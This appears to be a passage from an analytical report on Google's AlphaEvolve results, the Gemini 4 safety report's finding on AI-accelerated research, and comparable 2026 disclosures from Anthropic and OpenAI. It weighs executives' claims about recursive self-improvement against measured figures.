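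Vuskovic and Nawalgaria claimed more for the TPU work than the white paper did. The white paper described a single rewritten circuit, while they wrote that AlphaEvolve had "accelerated the design" of the next TPUs by discovering "more efficient arithmetic circuits". Google may have found more circuits by then, or the post may have overstated the original result. They gave no figure for the time, area or power saved.

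The general release followed in July 2026. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* explains that Google's service proposes candidate programs, the customer's own computers run and score them, and the customer sends back the results. A bank or a chip company can therefore keep its evaluator on its own machines.

Google had the scheduling rule in production nearly 19 months before AlphaEvolve's private preview and about 26 months before its general release. This long head start over customers resembles the pattern Apollo Research predicted, but the advantage was smaller than the dates suggest because anyone could use the open-source OpenEvolve from June 2025.

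The customers' gains were often much larger than Google's own:

| Customer | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna (payments) | Training one of its largest AI models | Twice as fast |
| JetBrains (programming tools) | Waiting time for code suggestions | 15–20% better |
| FM Logistic (warehousing) | Picking routes | 10.4% better |
| Kinaxis (supply-chain software) | Forecasting | 22% more accurate, with 90% less running time |
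| Schrödinger (drug and materials software) | Training and running models of atomic forces | About 4 times as fast |

Klarna doubled its training speed after testing roughly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks, while Google had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google's experts had already tuned Gemini's training software, and the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved took up only about 5% of the training time, so the difference doesn't mean that AlphaEvolve worked better at Klarna. Because a search's gains depend heavily on how much people have left to improve, the customers' results are a poor guide to what Google can still save.

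InfoQ points out that every performance figure came from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. But a paying customer can now run AlphaEvolve on its own code and measure the result, which nobody outside Google could do in May 2025. Such tests don't help outsiders check Google's savings.

### Cache policies, Spanner and smaller programs

Google published its first substantial set of new internal results on 7 May 2026, about a year after announcing AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve had "graduated from pilot testing" to become a core part of Google's infrastructure, and that Google regularly used it to optimize the design of its next TPUs. They gave figures for three kinds of software but none for the TPU work.

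One concerns caches, which are small, fast stores for data that a computer is likely to need again. When a cache fills up, a replacement policy determines what to discard. A common policy discards whatever has gone unused for longest. Suppose a cache has room for three items and a program repeatedly asks for A, B, C and D in that order. By the time the program returns to A, this policy has discarded it to make room for D, and every later request misses in the same way. A policy that discards the most recently used item would already hold the data for two of every three requests once the cache had filled. It would do worse than the first policy on many other patterns, so engineers look for policies that suit their own workloads.

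This problem suits AlphaEvolve because an evaluator can replay recorded requests and count the misses, and because a poor policy slows a program down without making its answers wrong. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found the new policies in two days, a task that had previously taken people months of concerted work. They don't say what kind of cache the policies are for, how many misses they avoid, or whether Google has put them into use.

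The Spanner result measures the improvement itself. Spanner is a large database system that Google runs for its own services and for customers. It stores data in a log-structured merge-tree, which collects new data in memory and writes it to storage as sorted files. Spanner doesn't edit finished files, so it has to merge them from time to time to remove outdated entries and keep searches fast, a process called compaction. Each merge rewrites existing data, so the database writes more data to storage than users asked it to. The ratio between the two amounts is called write amplification.

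A simplified example shows why the timing of merges matters. Suppose four files of 1 GB arrive one after another, with no overlap between them:

| | Merge whenever a file arrives | Wait for four files, then merge |
|---|---|---|
| First writing of the files | 4 GB | 4 GB |
| Copying during merges | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 GB | 4 GB |
| Total written | 13 GB | 8 GB |
| Write amplification | 3.25 | 2 |
| Most files a search may have to check | 2 | 4 |

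Delaying compaction saves a lot of writing but slows searches, because the data is spread over more files. A compaction heuristic has to balance the two. AlphaEvolve refined Spanner's heuristics and reduced write amplification by 20%, which would take a ratio of 10 down to 8. The storage hardware therefore has less writing to do, but Spanner doesn't necessarily run 20% faster or cost 20% less. Novikov and colleagues don't report how search times or the space taken up by outdated entries changed.

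AlphaEvolve contributed less directly to the third result. It "provided insights" for new compiler strategies that made software take up nearly 9% less storage. Many of a compiler's choices affect a program's size. For example, copying a short function into every place that uses it often makes the program faster but larger. The words "provided insights" suggest that engineers took ideas from AlphaEvolve's output and developed the strategies themselves, so some of the credit belongs to them. The saving was in the size of programs, but InfoQ lists it straight after the Spanner result as a 9% cut in "storage footprint", which could give the impression that Spanner's data shrank. Google hasn't said which programs it measured.

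Google gave no deployment dates for these results. If it was already using any of them when it opened the Cloud preview in December 2025, it waited about five months or longer to mention them, but it may have started later. Google therefore disclosed less about timing than it had in 2025, when it said the scheduling rule had been in use for "over a year".

Novikov and colleagues give even less detail about the uses closest to recursive self-improvement. They mention work on the building blocks of neural networks, artificial training data and safety measures for advanced models in a single sentence, with no figures. Better building blocks or training data could improve Gemini directly, whereas a better database mostly saves Google money. One figure for either would therefore have been more useful than all the storage figures for judging how far AI was helping to build better AI.

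### Whether Jeff Dean was describing the 2025 circuit

In the May 2026 report, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google integrated it directly into the silicon of its next-generation TPUs. The white paper described its circuit much more plainly, as a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits.

These could still be the same circuit. Google described only one in 2025 and said it would go into an upcoming TPU. Chips take a long time to design and manufacture, so a TPU that was upcoming in May 2025 could still be "next-generation" a year later. Dean also says that AlphaEvolve "began" by optimizing the lowest levels of the hardware, which sounds like a reference to early work. The rewrite could also have been simple even if no engineer would have thought to try it.

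On the other hand, Dean calls the circuit the "latest example" of TPUs helping to design their successors. Google had referred to several circuits in December, and by May 2026 it was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design, so Dean would have had newer ones to choose from. Google's public statements don't settle the question, because it hasn't named or published either circuit.

If Dean meant the 2025 circuit, he left out that synthesis tools had found the same improvement. If he meant a later one, Google has disclosed a second hardware result, possibly a better one, without saying how much area or power it saves.

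### DeepMind's assessment of October 2026

Google released Gemini 4 Argon, the first of its Gemini 4 models, on 13 October 2026. That day, Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's safety work on the model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. About five of the 217 pages in the accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) assess the risks of AI that does machine-learning research. Those pages are in the chapter on loss of control, the danger that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system.

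Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that the whole process, from an idea to a finished, better model, has not become significantly faster, even if individual stages have. It also found that AI is automating some components of the research while "humans remain involved".

The figures that reached the press mostly concern code. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives three of them:

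- AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code.
- The share of code changes in which AI did most of the work, with a threshold of about 75%, rose from about 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September.
- About 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

If the last two figures, 91% and 88%, cover the same changes, at least 79% of all changes must be both mostly AI-written and repeatedly guided by a person, since the figures add up to 179%. At most 12% are made without that guidance. According to 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, Google also states in its safety report that people must review every change before it goes into the shared code.

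That makes the first finding easier to believe, because engineers who no longer type code still have to instruct the agents and check their work. The code measure will soon stop being useful as a warning, because it can rise by at most nine more percentage points.

A finding of "no significant" acceleration does not rule out a small one. If AI had made Google's research 10% faster throughout the six months from April to September, Google would have finished the period about 18 days ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That would be hard to see in release dates, because a company can easily move a launch by 18 days for reasons such as extra testing.

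Google also had a stake in the answer, because its Frontier Safety Framework calls for extra precautions once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress. The report has separate subsections on independent outside testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but none for AI research. Nothing suggests that Google got the answer wrong, but an outside check would be most useful for the AI research assessment, because the evidence is internal records and the conclusion affects what the company must do next.

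### Kavukcuoglu's statement of November 2026

Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Demis Hassabis as Google DeepMind's chief in August, seemed to say something quite different in an interview that the Financial Times published on 29 November 2026. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he credited advances in recursive self-improvement with much of the recent gain in Gemini's abilities and with the faster pace of releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, in the 36 days from 13 October to 18 November.

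Some of the coverage made the statement sound more definite than it was. Faisal notes that the interview never directly quotes Kavukcuoglu using the words "recursive self-improvement", which are the newspaper's summary, and gives no figure for how much it helped. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, says Kavukcuoglu called it a "significant factor". *Google lo admite* (2026), from the Spanish outlet Qué!, presents the statement as an admission, but says that Google's own chips and its $205 billion of investment also supported Gemini 4. Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would never completely give up human oversight of the process.

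Timing can explain little of the difference between the two accounts. The code figures in the safety report end in September, and three of the four models came out after it, but the gap is short. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin made a similar claim the day after the Argon launch, in a recorded discussion of how Google had built the model. 凤凰网 reports that Brin said development inside Google was accelerating and models were now helping to build their successors, and that he cited the Flash models released before Gemini 4 as evidence. Brin added that Google would be several models further on by the time people watched the recording. So at least some of the later Gemini 4 models were probably well into development when the company published its finding of no significant acceleration.

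Different definitions of recursive self-improvement explain more of the apparent disagreement. Faisal uses the term for AI that helps researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Almost any serious use of AI in research would qualify, including the tiling rule that shortened Gemini's training in 2025, and such uses are consistent with Google's second finding that AI is automating some components. Other people use the term for something that hasn't happened yet. 凤凰网 cites a report by the company Gladstone AI, published in the same week as Brin's remarks, in which most of the researchers interviewed expected recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. Many of them worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind. A DeepMind researcher could share that expectation and still agree with Kavukcuoglu about what Google's models were doing.

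AI can also be a major factor in progress without making progress faster. Suppose a laboratory found 100 useful improvements last year, all by hand. The easy ones are now gone, so this year its researchers find 70 and its AI agents find 30. AI accounts for 30% of the gains, and progress would have slowed sharply without it, but the total is still 100, so progress is no faster than last year. In that case, Kavukcuoglu's statement about quality and the safety report's first finding would both be correct.

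This doesn't fully resolve the claim about faster releases. Four launches in 36 days is a fast schedule, but Faisal describes the models as variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth. A company can launch several versions of one advance in quick succession without having done the underlying research any faster. Alphabet also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and more computing would have helped with both quality and pace. To separate the effect of AI research agents from that of new chips, Google would need a comparison it hasn't published, such as how long similar projects took with and without the agents.

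The two statements therefore don't strictly contradict each other. The safety report formally assesses the whole research process, while Kavukcuoglu's remark is an executive's judgment about one cause of recent success and isn't based on a measurement. The assessment deserves more weight on the question of speed. Kavukcuoglu had reasons to stress the benefits of AI-driven research, since investors had cut Alphabet's value by about half a trillion dollars in one day in October over its AI spending. Still, Brin and Kavukcuoglu can see projects that no public report covers, and agent use was growing so quickly in 2026 that an assessment could go out of date within months.

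Vihan Jain, who leads Gemini's work on recursive self-improvement, wrote that teams doing post-training (the training a model receives after its main run) had moved from asking for chips to asking for an allowance of Argon use, according to 凤凰网. Researchers were apparently treating access to the model as a scarce resource, like computing. On a DeepMind podcast in November, though, Kavukcuoglu said that agents controlled only part of the computing used to train the next Gemini generation and that people still chose the direction. Google could publish that part as a percentage each year, which would be much more informative than the code share.

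### What Anthropic and OpenAI published

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, Google's main American competitors, described AI's role in their own research. Their statements are hard to compare with Google's because each company reported something different.

In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a long safety document) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which the company refers to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" and says that it has therefore limited how well Claude helps outsiders build advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. These figures don't measure how much the models accelerate development. Users could not see the limits, and Anthropic retreated from the policy after researchers objected. The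 AI researcher Jeremy Howard complained that the company would keep using its best model for its own research while hindering everyone else's, which would widen the gap between what developers can do internally and what outsiders can do.

OpenAI gave more detail. In early September it published a post on how its researchers use AI, along with the methods behind its measurements, and said it hoped to establish a norm of public disclosure. Fortune (2026) called the picture "unusually granular". One chart shows what the median researcher spends on coding agents each day. From Willison's copy, the approximate values are:

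| 2026 | Daily spending per researcher |
|---|---|
| February | Near $0 |
| April | $50 |
| June | $150 |
| Late August | $600 |

Spending $600 a day comes to $12,600 in a month of 21 working days, about 15 times the monthly spending per developer at the company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Willison guesses that the jump after July came when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the chart shows the effect of an internal deployment before the model's release, and readers could see it in September.

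However, spending can rise because researchers give agents more work or because they switch to a more expensive model, and neither guarantees more research. A fourfold rise could come from twice as much use at twice the price. The chart also doesn't show whether the agents' work was any good, and neither does Google's count of AI-written changes.

| | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Google, October 2026 |
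|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Share of traffic affected by limits on outside AI development | Daily agent spending per researcher | Share of code changes in which AI did most of the work |
| Change over time | None in the passage | Near $0 to about $600, February to late August | 44% to 91%, April to September |
| Statement on progress | Recent models can accelerate their own development | It doesn't yet know how to reach full, aligned self-improvement safely | No significant end-to-end acceleration |

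Of the three companies, only Google judges the speed of the whole process in its statement here. OpenAI's chart is better for tracking monthly changes. Combining the two would be better than using either alone, because a rising input with no change in overall speed would be evidence of a bottleneck, while a rise in both would be a warning.

These figures are unlikely to settle the disagreement that Toner and colleagues described in January 2026. People who expect full automation of AI research can cite the rapidly growing use of agents, while the lack of overall acceleration is available as evidence to those who see only better software tools.

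### More frequent reports, but few dates

Google certainly reported more often after May 2025. In the year to the end of November 2026, it made at least five public statements about gains from its own AI:

| Date | Occasion | New information about Google's own gains | When the gain began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | Cloud preview | None, apart from the plural "circuits" | Not given |
| 7 May 2026 | AlphaEvolve progress report | Cache, Spanner and software-storage results; regular use in TPU design | Not given |
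| July 2026 | General release | None; repeats results from May | Not given |
| 13 October 2026 | Argon safety report | AI's share of code changes; finding on overall acceleration | Figures for April and September |
| 29 November 2026 | Kavukcuoglu's interview | A cause for faster releases, without a figure | Not given |

Google published its September figures for code changes in mid-October. OpenAI was quicker still, publishing a chart with data almost up to the date of its post. Both examples show that a large developer can measure its internal use of AI and report it promptly. But nobody outside Google can calculate the delay before disclosure for the results most like the scheduling rule, in which AlphaEvolve changed something and Google kept using it. The delay for Spanner's new heuristics could be a month or more than a year.

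The reports did become more complete in one important way, because the October finding covers AI research as a whole. In May 2025, Google had published four engineering successes, with no failures and no overall assessment. The October finding that AI has not significantly accelerated research is modest, and Google had little commercial reason to advertise it. Outsiders can also compare it with next year's report, provided Google asks the same question again.

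The detailed figures are less useful for that purpose because Google measured something different each time. Write amplification can't be added to training time, and neither can be compared with a share of code changes. The 0.7% figure for the scheduling rule is also still from 2025, although the mix of jobs has had more than two years to change and newer AlphaEvolve rules may have replaced that rule.
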